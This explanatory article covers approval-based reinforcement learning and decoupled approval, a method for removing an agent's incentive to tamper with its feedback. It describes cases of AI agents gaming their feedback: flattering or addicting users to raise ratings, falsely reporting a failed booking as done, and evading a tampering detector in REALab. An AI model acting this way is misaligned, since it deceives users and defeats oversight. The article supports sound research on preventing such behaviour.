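# Approval-based reinforcement learning and the cost of human feedback

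## Learning from approval, and how feedback can be tampered with

Approval-based reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by having a person score its actions, so that the agent learns to choose actions that score well. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the score comes from the environment, as points do in a video game. Approval suits tasks for which nobody can write down a scoring rule but a person can recognise a good move, though it has the drawback that someone must supply the scores. AI safety researchers are also interested in it because it weakens an agent's incentive to interfere with the process that scores it. One variant, decoupled approval, removes that incentive under certain assumptions.

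### An assistant and its ratings

As an example, a software assistant runs errands for a single user, who rates it. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including the user's mood and habits as well as their calendar and unread mail. An *action* is something the assistant can do in that state, such as sending a reminder. The *policy* is the assistant's rule for choosing actions, which assigns a probability to every action in every state. A *reward* is a number for how well things are going at one step, such as how satisfied the user is at that moment.

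A reinforcement learner adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard objective as the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that is four steps away counts for $10 \times 0.9^4$, or about 6.6, now.

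Suppose, with invented numbers, that on Monday the assistant can either nag the user to book Friday's train or suggest a game. Nagging brings a satisfaction of 1 on Monday and 10 on Friday, when the user travels cheaply. The game brings 4 on Monday and nothing afterwards. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, nagging is worth about 7.6, more than the game. With $\gamma$ at zero, only Monday counts, and the game is worth more. So a reward learner needs to look ahead. It also has to work out that Friday's satisfaction came from Monday's nagging and not from one of the many things the assistant did in between. Researchers call tracing a reward to the action that caused it the credit assignment problem.

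### Approval already contains the consequences

In approval-based reinforcement learning, the rater considers the later consequences of each action. Asked how good it would be to send the reminder now, the user thinks of Friday and answers 8, but gives the game a 4. Because these scores already account for later consequences, an agent that added up future scores as well would count those consequences twice. It should take whichever action has the highest expected approval at the present step, which amounts to running a standard algorithm with the discount factor set to zero. This is called *myopic optimisation*. The agent still sends the reminder, because the user took Friday into account when scoring it.

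In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) likewise argue that human feedback makes learning easier. An attentive trainer responds to an action within moments, having already weighed its long-term effects, so the signal directly labels recent behaviour. Credit assignment then only requires matching a button press with the last second or two. They also warn that the labels change over time. Trainers probably raise their standards as the agent improves, so an action praised in the first hour may earn no praise in the third.

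*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines approval as a function $\delta(s,a)$ that only has to be higher for action $a_1$ than for $a_2$ whenever the rater would prefer the agent to take $a_1$ in state $s$. An *approval-optimal* policy has the highest expected approval in every state. Whether such a policy also does the task well depends on the rater, and the paper assumes that the rater knows the environment well enough to judge. That is a large assumption for any task in which the agent is supposed to outperform the rater.

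One common way to learn from such scores is the policy-gradient update. Write $\theta$ for the adjustable numbers inside the policy, usually the weights of a neural network, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability the policy gives to action $a$ in state $s$. After each score the learner sets

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha \, \tilde d \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The update moves the weights in the direction that makes the action just scored more probable in that state, by an amount proportional to the score $\tilde d$ and a small step size $\alpha$. A negative score moves the weights the opposite way. Ordinary policy-gradient methods use a discounted sum of later rewards in place of this single score. The tilde indicates that $\tilde d$ is the score the learner received, which may not be the score the rater meant to give.

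### Raising the ratings by changing the user

A rating measures the assistant's usefulness only if the assistant does not interfere with the rating process. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) describes an assistant that makes its user dependent on addictive games. The user's preferences become easier to predict and therefore easier to satisfy, so the ratings go up, but the user would not have endorsed any of this beforehand. Such behaviour is called *tampering* because it changes the feedback the learner receives without improving what the feedback is meant to measure.

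*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) reserves the word "tampering" for inappropriate influence on the reward process itself, whether that process is a program, a sensor or a person. It distinguishes this from "gaming", where an agent gets a good score for the wrong thing. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) retells a well-known case in which an agent in a boat-racing game circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and lost every race. This was gaming because the game computed its points exactly as programmed, but the designers had picked a poor measure.

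Experiments already show small versions of the problem. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users, and the model learned to report that a booking had gone through when its booking tool had failed. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) involves no human rater. Its agent solved a gridworld task in 20 of 20 training runs, but in only 4 of 20 when it also had a free action that refilled its own reward signal. The problem can also arise without the learner acting on the rater. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a language model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". Training on comparisons between its answers pushed the word into nearly all of them, though the judges did not favor it.

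Myopic optimisation gives some protection against tampering. Getting a user hooked on games takes weeks. If each suggestion lifts all later ratings by a tenth of a point, an agent that adds up future rewards can gain by making these suggestions repeatedly, while a myopic agent compares 4.1 with the reminder's 8 and sends the reminder. The protection fails if the assistant can also send a flattering message that works at once. The user, thinking clearly, would score the message 3, but a flattered user adds 6 points to the next score. If the user scores the message after being flattered by it, the learner receives 9, which is more than the reminder's 8. A myopic agent therefore does not work towards a later chance to tamper, but it does tamper when that immediately raises its reward. Uesato and colleagues expect this to matter more when actions are large, since a single high-level instruction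 can set off a long chain of smaller steps.

### The corrupt feedback decision process

Standard theory doesn't account for tampered feedback, because it assumes that the agent sees the true reward. The usual model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for how each action changes the state, and a reward function. Kumar and colleagues extend it to a *corrupt feedback* decision process by adding queries, feedback, and a function that can alter the feedback before it reaches the learner.

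| Element | Symbol | In the assistant example |
|---|---|---|
| State | $S_t$ | Calendar, mail, the user's mood and beliefs |
| Taken action | $A_t$ | What the assistant does |
| Query | $K_t$ | The action the user is to score |
| True feedback | $D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t)$ | The score by the user's own, uninfluenced preferences |
| Corruption function | $c$ | How flattery or one-sided information changes that score |
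| Observed feedback | $\tilde D_{t+1}$ | The score that reaches the learner, equal to $c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1})$ |

At each step the agent takes an action and submits a query. The rater answers with the true feedback, the world moves to its next state, and a corruption function converts the answer into the feedback the learner receives. *Corruption* is the difference between the true feedback and the received feedback. It depends on the next state, $S_{t+1}$, so the agent's actions can affect it. For example, a flattering message changes the user's mood, which is part of the next state, and this alters the score. The model also includes a true reward function, which the learner never sees and which is used only to evaluate the agent afterwards.

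Any guarantee of good performance has to assume some limit on the corruption. Everitt and colleagues, working in 2017 with a forerunner of this model, proved that if the corruption can take any form, then in the worst case no learner can cut its shortfall against the best policy to less than half of the largest shortfall possible. The proof pairs every world with another in which good and bad are swapped and the corruption is reversed too, so that the agent observes exactly the same rewards in both. It must therefore behave the same way in both, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. In their example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. From its data, the robot cannot rule out that the shower reading is correct and the reward for baking cakes is faulty.

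Uesato and colleagues therefore consider only corruption that adds a fixed amount in each state, $c(s,k,d) = d + c_s$, regardless of which action is queried. The flattered user who adds 6 points to everything fits this *query-independent* form, but a user whom the assistant has persuaded to like flattery in particular does not.

### Two meanings of aligned incentives

An algorithm has *aligned incentives* if learning moves the agent towards actions the rater truly approves of rather than towards actions that corrupt the score. Uesato and colleagues make this precise in two ways.

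A learning algorithm has aligned *convergence* incentives if its sequence of policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ converges, with probability one, to a policy that is approval-optimal under the true feedback $\delta$. This definition is hard to apply to neural networks, because one can rarely prove that their training converges to any particular policy.

Aligned *update* incentives concern each step along the way. Let $\bar R(\theta)$ be the expected true approval, in a given state, of an action drawn from the policy with weights $\theta$. Let $\bar\theta_{t+1}$ be the average of the new weights over all the actions and scores that chance could have produced at that step. The requirement is that

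$$\bar R(\bar\theta_{t+1}) \ge \bar R(\theta_t)$$

for every state and every step. A single unlucky update may still push the wrong way; the average one may not lower true approval.

The flattery example fails both tests. The learner can send only the reminder or the flattering message, and it receives 8 for the reminder and 9 for the flattery, so the average update shifts probability towards flattery. True approval falls from step to step, and training ends at a policy that flatters. Decoupled approval fixes this by having the rater score an action drawn independently of the one the agent takes, so that the 6 extra points no longer favour flattery. Both definitions cover what an algorithm learns but not how quickly, so an algorithm can satisfy them and still need more scores than any person could give.

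### From TAMER to the 2020 papers

Training by approval is older than the worry about tampering. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) used it to save time. Nine people, four of them with no background in computer science, taught an agent to play Tetris by pressing buttons for good and bad moves. The agent fitted a simple model to their signals and always chose the move with the highest predicted approval. By its third game it cleared about 66 lines on average, while the fastest automatic learner in the comparison needed 120 games to reach 50. But the agent peaked at roughly 66 lines, and two slower methods cleared hundreds of thousands after 3,000 and 5,000 games. Knox and Stone suspected that their simple learning rule limited the agent more than the trainers did.

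Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed approval-directed agents in a 2014 essay, now available on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. In the essay, an agent called Arthur estimates how a person called Hugh would rate each possible action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano offered this as an alternative to giving a machine a goal, because a slightly wrong goal can set a capable machine against its users, who will want to correct it. If Hugh is careless, Arthur only becomes half-hearted in its work.

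Christiano also saw that the size of the ratings matters when Arthur is unsure how Hugh would rate an action. For example, Arthur is about to drive over a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. To prevent this, Hugh has to rate a fatal crossing far below an unnecessary detour, which is more work than picking the best action.

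For the version in which Arthur learns from examples of Hugh's ratings, Christiano wrote that Arthur "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments". The flattering assistant shows that this claim holds only if an action cannot affect its own score. In 2017 Everitt and colleagues gave the name *decoupled* reinforcement learning to methods that learn about a state from feedback given in other states. In 2020 an overlapping group at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, combined decoupling with Christiano's proposal in the two papers that supply most of the definitions above.

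Those papers left the problem of collecting enough approval for later work. A simulator produces a reward at every step, so a learner can take a hundred million steps using only computing time. Each approval from a person requires wages or patience, and careful approval takes longer. In one formulation, Christiano imagined Hugh having a few hours to think about a single action. In the same essay, he notes that data on cause and effect are much more plentiful than data on what a user approves of. Uesato and colleagues used a neural network in place of the human rater, called their algorithms data inefficient, and wrote that improving on this is especially important because human feedback is costly.

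## Decoupled approval in a simulated 3D world

Uesato and colleagues proved that decoupled approval removes the gain from tampering when corruption does not depend on the query. They then tested it in a simulated 3D world where agents could push the blocks that held their scores.

### What ordinary approval learning optimises

Suppose an agent in state $s$ takes action $a$ and arrives in state $S'$. In ordinary approval learning the query is that same action, so with query-independent corruption the learner receives $\delta(s,a) + c_{S'}$. A myopic learner that maximises this number ends up with the policy

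$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big( \delta(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[c_{S'} \mid s, a] \big).$$

The second term is the average corruption the action causes. An action the rater dislikes can still have the highest total if it leads often enough to a state with a large positive offset.

Let $g$ be how much the rater truly prefers the best action to the tampering one, and let $D$ be how much more likely the tampering action is to reach the corrupting state. Tampering earns more approval than the best action when the offset exceeds $g/D$. In the assistant example, the user's true scores are 8 for the reminder and 3 for the flattering message, so $g$ is 5. If flattery always works, $D$ is 1 and an offset of 6 is enough. If it works half the time, the offset must exceed 10, so with an offset of 6 the assistant keeps sending reminders. A rater could in principle defend against tampering by giving more extreme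 scores, but would have to know in advance how large the offset can get.

Another defence is to score each action before the agent takes it. The agent would describe a proposed action in words, wait for a person's score, and only then act, so the action could not affect its own score. Uesato and colleagues use this scheme to explain decoupled approval, but they call the scheme impractical because the agent would have to wait for a person at every step. Decoupled approval lets the rater answer later. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues also related the work to counterfactual oracles, question-answering systems that train only on answers no person has read, when they announced it on the forum LessWrong.

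### The policy-gradient version, step by step

*Decoupled approval policy gradients*, or DA-PG, is a small change to the policy-gradient method. The learner starts with some initial weights $\theta$ and repeats four steps:

1. It observes the current state $s$.
2. It draws two actions independently from its current policy: $a$, which it will take, and $k$, which it will ask about.
3. It takes $a$, and the world moves to $s'$. The rater scores $k$, and the learner receives $\tilde d = c(s', k, \delta(s,k))$.
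4. It changes the weights by $\alpha \, \tilde d \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$.

If the learner always set $k$ equal to $a$, this would be ordinary approval learning. In DA-PG, the score changes the probability of the queried action, and the taken action matters only because it affects $s'$ and therefore the corruption.

The queries still stay close to the agent's behaviour, because the rater judges actions in the agent's present state and most often sees the actions the agent is most likely to take. The decoupled methods of 2017 could instead use feedback about a randomly chosen state. This separates feedback from behaviour more fully, but uses some of the rater's effort on states the agent may rarely visit.

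### Why the corruption cancels

The proof is short. Averaged over everything that chance decides in one step, the update is proportional to

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde d \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]
&= \mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}] \; \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] \\
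&= \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The first line substitutes the assumed form of the corruption. The second line uses independence. The corruption depends on $a$, through $s'$, while the gradient depends on $k$, and the learner drew $a$ and $k$ separately, so the average of their product is the product of their averages. The last line drops the corruption term because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero. (Statisticians call this gradient the score function, though it has nothing to do with the rater's scores.) It averages to zero because probabilities always sum to 1:

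$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \sum_k \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

A policy can make some actions more likely only by making others less likely. A bonus that applies equally to every query therefore has no effect on the average update, which is the same as ordinary approval learning would make without corruption.

For example, suppose the assistant is equally likely to send the reminder and the flattering message, and a single weight controls the balance between them through the logistic function. The gradient is then $+\tfrac12$ when the queried action is the reminder and $-\tfrac12$ when it is the flattering message. The queried and executed actions can combine in four ways, each with probability one quarter.

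| Taken action | Queried action | Score received | Push towards the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Reminder | 8 | +4 |
| Reminder | Flattery | 3 | −1.5 |
| Flattery | Reminder | 14 | +7 |
| Flattery | Flattery | 9 | −4.5 |

The average push is +1.25, the same as if flattery had no effect on the user, because the flattered user's 6 extra points add 3 to the push in the third row and subtract 3 from it in the fourth. Ordinary approval learning produces only the first and last rows, which average −0.25, so it drifts towards flattery.

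The 6 points still cancel when the agent already flatters nine times out of ten. The two draws will then usually both be flattery, and the inflated score will reinforce it. But the few queries about the reminder also mostly reach a flattered user, so their scores are inflated too. The gradient is 0.9 for the reminder and 0.1 for flattery, which makes up for the reminder being queried less often.

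This result holds for any policy with adjustable weights, including a neural network. The guarantees about incentives are narrower, because Uesato and colleagues proved aligned update incentives only for a policy that blends two fixed policies using one adjustable weight. In that case, the average update shifts the blend towards whichever of the two has the higher true approval. Convergence to an approval-optimal policy follows only when expected approval is a concave function of the weights. This isn't guaranteed for a neural network, so the learner could get stuck at a suboptimal local maximum.

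The proof does not require the rater to know anything about tampering. The researchers call such a rater *tampering-agnostic* and consider this property important because raters typically find it hard to recognise every form of tampering.

### The Q-learning version

Q-learning stores an estimate $Q(s,k)$ of how good each action is in each state, and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. *Decoupled approval Q-learning*, or DA-QL, again draws the taken and queried actions independently. After each query it moves the estimate for the queried action part of the way towards the score it received:

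$$Q(s,k) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,k) + \alpha \, \tilde d.$$

The corruption inflates all the estimates for a state by the same amount on average, so the estimates are wrong but the differences between them are correct. Uesato and colleagues proved that $Q(s,k) - Q(s,k')$ converges with probability one to $\delta(s,k) - \delta(s,k')$. The agent therefore ranks its actions as the rater truly would, so DA-QL has aligned convergence incentives.

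The proof covers agents that store a separate value for every state and action, not agents that use a neural network. It also requires the agent to make larger updates for actions it rarely queries. Without this correction, DA-QL can end up tampering even though it draws its queries independently.

### Feedback stored in blocks

Most simulated environments deliver rewards through a channel that the agent cannot touch, so they cannot show whether it would tamper with them. Kumar and colleagues built REALab to remove that protection by passing feedback through *registers*, which are physical objects inside the simulated world. In the experiments, each register was made of two blocks, and the distance between them encoded a number. A program sets the distance to match the score, and the learner receives whatever distance it finds when it reads the register. An agent corrupts the next score if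 it pushes the offset block, and all the scores that follow if it pushes the base block.

In the main task, Unlock Door, the agent controls a figure with a first-person view and has a fixed time to collect apples. Small apples worth 1 each are scattered around a large room. Standing on a sensor opens a door to a large apple worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

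Uesato and colleagues compared the score written to the register with the score read from it. They counted an episode as tampering if the two ever differed by more than 10. This measure does not distinguish deliberate pushes from accidental knocks.

The rater was a neural network. To make it, the researchers first trained a secure-reward agent, which received the true rewards directly, bypassing the blocks, and learned to estimate the long-term value of every action. To rate a queried action, they took this agent's estimate for it and subtracted the average across all actions, so a better-than-average action scored above zero. In Unlock Door the network was tampering-agnostic, because nothing in its training penalised moving the blocks.

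### Results in Unlock Door

Each approval agent trained for eight hours, or roughly 100 million steps, and standard reinforcement learning ran for 24 hours. The table gives averages over two training runs, with 5,000 test episodes.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
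| DA-QL | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| DA-PG | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The secure-reward agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is probably how often an agent bumps into them while gathering apples. DA-PG matched this rate, but DA-QL did not. Uesato and colleagues suggest that DA-QL's correction for actions it rarely asks about may work less well with a neural network, though they leave other explanations open. Without the correction, DA-QL tampered in 19% of episodes.

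Most of the fall in tampering came with the switch from standard reinforcement learning to myopic approval, before decoupling. Videos of approval Q-learning are consistent with this. The agent gathered apples as intended until its route brought it near a register, then spun round with the register or threw it, and afterwards returned to the task. It made no detours to reach registers. The DA-QL agent ignored the registers.

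The comparison with standard reinforcement learning is imperfect, though, because the approval agents learned from a network that had already mastered the task, while the standard agent had to find a solution from rewards alone. The standard agent's training was also unstable, partly because successful tampering produced returns around 300 times the usual size, and its tampering rate varied by 20 percentage points across three runs. The paired comparisons show the effect of decoupling more reliably because they keep the rater and the learning method the same. In these comparisons, decoupling cut tampering by 12 percentage points for policy gradients and 14 for Q-learning, while the variation between runs was less than 3 points.

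Decoupling had less effect on task return. Returns varied between runs by up to about 1, so the difference between 13.4 and 13.7 means little. Q-learning's return rose more, from 9.5 to 11.9. An agent that occasionally throws a register and then goes back to gathering apples loses little return in this environment.

Uesato and colleagues also trained a network on labelled examples to detect tampering. They penalised the agent for suspected tampering and ended the episode when the estimated probability of tampering passed one half. When tested on a new agent, the detector caught every episode with tampering. But an agent trained against the detector eventually learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes and did so undetected in 46% of all episodes. The secure-reward agent gained nothing by evading the detector, and adding the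 detector cut its accidental tampering from 6% to 2%. The researchers therefore recommend combining detection with an algorithm that doesn't reward undetected tampering.

### Seek-Avoid and 1,000 small problems

Seek-Avoid is a simpler task in the same 3D world, in which the agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones. The standard reinforcement learning agent tampered in 68% of episodes and earned a return of 1.6. The myopic agents rarely tampered, whether or not they used decoupled approval. Approval policy gradients and DA-PG both had a tampering rate of 1%, with returns of 14.4 and 13.7 respectively. Approval Q-learning had a tampering rate of 1% and a return of 10.0, while DA-QL had a rate of 3% and a return of 13.4.

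Myopia alone is not enough to prevent tampering. For this task the researchers had trained the rating network to penalise tampering, using access to both the true and the received feedback. With a tampering-agnostic network they saw frequent tampering, both by the agent that supplied the ratings and by agents trained on them. Decoupling makes an agent follow the rater's true approval, so it offers no protection if the rater approves of routes that run through the blocks.

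A third experiment isolated the effect of decoupling more fully. The researchers generated 1,000 random problems, each with 10 states and 4 actions, and gave each state its own offset, larger in scale than the rewards. The rater was again an agent trained on the true rewards, and an agent counted as successful if its true return exceeded 80% of the rater's. DA-PG succeeded in all 1,000 problems and approval policy gradients in 35% of them. These problems satisfy the paper's assumption by construction and are small enough to need no neural network. The results therefore confirm that the theory works under its own conditions, but they don't show how often real feedback meets them.

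### A rater that costs nothing to ask

No person gave feedback in any of these experiments. DA-PG sends a query at every step, so 100 million steps require about 100 million scores. At one score per second, a person would need more than three years of nonstop work to provide them. Uesato and colleagues note that many of their agents stopped improving much earlier, and that they were studying what the algorithms eventually learn, not how fast they learn it. They also caution that, with sample sizes this large, their efficiency comparisons may be irrelevant to many practical settings.

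Decoupling may also require more effort from a human rater for each query, on top of the number of queries. A person scoring an action the agent didn't take has to imagine what would have happened instead of watching it. For example, a user who has just received a reminder must say how good it would have been to suggest a game instead, including how Friday would have gone. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this makes approval harder to give. Their 2020 experiments could not measure the extra effort because the simulated rater was a network that produces a value for every action, whether or not the agent takes it.

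A related difficulty is that the network scored each action as if the agent would play well from then on. Such a rater would recommend a path along a cliff edge to a beginner if it were the best route for a sure-footed walker, however dangerous it was for the beginner. Ideally, scores would reflect how the agent currently behaves and change as it improves, but the researchers suspect that people would find it unnatural to give feedback this way.

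The paper points out that a human rater can give nearly equal scores to actions that hardly matter and very different scores to actions that do, which directs learning towards the important decisions. Copying a demonstrator lacks this advantage because it treats every departure from the demonstration alike.

To address the data problem, Uesato and colleagues suggest semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent also learns from the plentiful experience that nobody has scored. They mention two earlier approval methods, neither of them decoupled, that mastered simple games with less than 15 minutes of human feedback. Their suggestions for future work include finding forms of feedback "requiring less of the feedback provider" that still allow aligned incentives.

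### The assumption about corruption

The cancellation depends on corruption being additive and independent of the query, and some restriction of this kind is unavoidable. If tampering overwrites every score with the same constant, the scores carry no information. More generally, the 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues rules out a useful worst-case guarantee when corruption can take any form.

Researchers can choose different restrictions, however. Everitt and colleagues assumed that designers can secure some states completely, such as those where the agent is back in the laboratory, and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt. They considered requiring the received reward to be close to the true one but dropped the idea because all their examples violated it. For example, their robot in the shower receives the maximum reward for something worth almost nothing. Uesato and colleagues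 allowed corruption of any size in every state but required that it never favour one query over another.

An experiment with imitation learning shows why the additive form matters. The feedback there is the action a demonstrator would choose, which the researchers stored in the blocks as a whole number. Bumping a block can change that number to one for a different action, so the agent learns the wrong action. When feedback passed through the blocks, one imitation method got about half its usual return and another about a quarter. The same bump adds a constant to an approval score, which on average doesn't disrupt approval learning.

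Small departures from the assumption are easy to find. If the scale stops at 10, a flattered user who would otherwise give the reminder 14 can only give it 10. Flattery gets 9, so a true gap of 5 shrinks to 1. The scores still rank the reminder above flattery, but they carry less information.

*Self-aggrandizing* actions are more serious. This is the paper's term for actions that raise the score specifically for queries about themselves. Suppose the assistant's message also persuades the user that flattering messages are what a good assistant sends. The user then adds 12 points when asked about flattery and none when asked about the reminder. If the assistant flatters with probability $p$, a query about flattery receives on average

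$$3 + 12p,$$

while a query about the reminder receives 8. Learning moves towards flattery once $p$ exceeds $5/12$, or about 42%. Below that, it moves away. Ordinary approval learning moves towards flattery at any $p$, because a query about flattery then always follows flattery and receives 15.

So decoupling can still help when the assumption fails, if the agent rarely tampers to begin with. Uesato and colleagues conjecture something similar, though they did not prove it. They suspect it explains their results in REALab, where the assumption does not strictly hold either. The arithmetic above also depends on the persuasion wearing off after one score. If the user stays persuaded, flattery scores 15 whatever the assistant has just done, so asking about an independently drawn action makes no difference.

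The guarantees also apply only during training. An agent that never benefits from tampering while it learns might still tamper in situations unlike those it trained on. Uesato and colleagues leave open how a neural network would generalise.

### Work since 2020

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct test or extension of DA-PG or DA-QL, with or without human raters. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) take up a related idea in *MONA*, which keeps myopic optimisation and approval but drops the independent query. They describe decoupled approval as a similar approach that relies on stronger assumptions.

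One of their experiments used a scheme they call "conceptually related to decoupled approval". They scored an action by letting a frozen model complete the task from that point and using the result, instead of asking a rater how promising the action looked. The agent learned to exploit this by passing hidden information to the frozen model. But the score depended on what followed the agent's own action, and DA-PG removes that dependence. So the failure shows a risk of scoring actions by their outcomes and isn't evidence against decoupled queries. A small follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), replaces the exact approval signal with learned ones, again without separate queries.

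Other researchers have tackled tampering without using approval. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, screen each new experience before an agent learns from it. When an experience has a surprising reward, their program forecasts two versions of the agent, one trained with the experience and one without. It rates both using the agent's current estimate of what is valuable, and discards the experience if the version trained with it rates worse. In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, this method performed nearly as well as training on the true reward.

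The method needs no human scores during training, but it needs a starting set of experience free of tampering. It made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower, and it fails if the agent's initial estimate already assigns value to the wrong thing. Opryshko and colleagues cite the REALab paper but do not compare their method with decoupled approval.

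## Why so many queries are needed: a two-action example

Decoupled approval cancels the effect of tampering only on average. Individual scores are still corrupted, so the learner has to collect enough of them for the corruption to average out. In an appendix, Uesato and colleagues give a small example that shows how many scores this takes. They use it to explain a failure of DA-QL, the Q-learning version of decoupled approval, but it also helps explain why DA-PG, the policy-gradient version, needs so much feedback.

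### From bias to noise

In this example, the rater's true approval is 1 for the good action and 0 for the corrupting action. Taking the corrupting action leads to a state that adds 10 to the score for that step, whichever action the rater was asked about.

In ordinary approval learning, the agent always asks about the action it took, so it receives 1 for the good action and 10 for the corrupting one. These scores contain no noise, so after one score for each action, the agent wrongly ranks the corrupting action higher.

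With decoupling, a query about the good action returns 1 or 11, and a query about the corrupting action returns 0 or 10, depending on which action the agent took. The good action now scores 1 higher on average, but in a single pair of queries the corrupting action can easily score higher. For example, if the agent takes each action while asking about it, the good action scores 1 and the corrupting action scores 10. Decoupling has replaced bias with noise, which is an improvement because extra queries average out noise but not bias. However, someone has to answer those extra queries.

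### Counting the queries

Theorists call the number of requests for feedback an algorithm's *query complexity*. *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) analyzes it separately from the performance an agent loses while it learns. Uesato and colleagues don't give a query complexity for decoupled approval, but one follows from their assumptions if the policy stays fixed.

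Suppose the agent takes the corrupting action with probability $p$, and that doing so adds $L$ to the score. The added amount is then $L$ with probability $p$ and zero otherwise, which gives it a variance of $L^2p(1-p)$. If the agent collects $n$ scores for each action and compares the two averages, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of its error) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2L^2p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

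A common rule of thumb asks for a difference of two standard errors. Here that means the agent ranks the actions correctly about 98% of the time. The true gap is 1, so the agent needs

$$n = 8L^2p(1-p)$$

queries about each action.

| Added to the score ($L$) | Probability of tampering ($p$) | Queries needed per action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 200 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 38 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 20,000 |

With secure, noiseless feedback, one query about each action would do.

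The number of queries needed grows with the square of the ratio of $L$ to the true gap. If a rater spread the true scores ten times further apart and the corruption stayed the same size, the number would fall by a factor of 100.

The figure of 38 is too low for DA-PG, because it assumes that the agent asks about both actions equally often. DA-PG draws its queries from the same policy as its actions, so an agent that tampers on 5% of steps asks about tampering on only 5% of them. The scores are less noisy, but useful comparisons are rarer, and the two effects cancel exactly. The agent therefore needs about $4L^2$ queries in total whatever the value of $p$, which is 400 when $L$ is 10 and 40,000 when $L$ is 100. At one answer per second, a person would need about seven minutes to answer 400 queries and eleven hours to answer 40,000, to settle a single choice between two actions.

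### Subtracting the average for each next state

Policy-gradient methods usually reduce noise with a *baseline*, a number the learner subtracts from each score before updating. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a baseline adds no bias if it does not depend on the action whose probability the update changes. Corruption cancels in DA-PG for the same reason.

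In the 2020 experiments, the DA-PG agents' network predicted a baseline of this kind from the current state. Subtracting it removes the usual level of the scores in that state, but cannot remove the effect of tampering that the agent has just done, because the current state does not determine which action the agent will draw.

The next state does contain that information. Under the paper's assumptions, the learner could subtract the average score it has seen after each next state, although Uesato and colleagues do not propose this. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, the average is

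$$b(s,s') = \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}.$$

Subtracting it from the received score $\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$ removes $c_{s'}$ and leaves how much the rater prefers the queried action to the policy's average choice. The subtraction introduces no bias, because the agent draws the queried action independently of the action that produces $s'$.

The table shows the effect when the agent takes each action half the time and a single weight controls the balance between them. Each push is the score minus the baseline, multiplied by $+\tfrac12$ for a query about the good action or $-\tfrac12$ for a query about the corrupting one. A positive push makes the good action more likely.

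| Taken action | Queried action | Score | Push, no baseline | Push, overall average (5.5) subtracted | Push, next-state average subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 1 | +0.5 | −2.25 | +0.25 |
| Good | Corrupting | 0 | 0 | +2.75 | +0.25 |
| Corrupting | Good | 11 | +5.5 | +2.75 | +0.25 |
| Corrupting | Corrupting | 10 | −5 | −2.25 | +0.25 |

The average push is +0.25 in every column, but the noise differs. Without a baseline, the learner needs about 880 queries before the average push is two standard errors above zero. Subtracting the overall average reduces this to 400. Subtracting the next-state average instead makes every update push by the right amount.

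The learner must first estimate that average, which takes very little data in this example. Any two scores for different actions with the same next state differ by the true gap, since they are either 11 and 10 or 1 and 0. An agent that takes each action half the time needs fewer than four queries on average to get such a pair. Asking the rater to score both actions at the same moment would also give the true gap.

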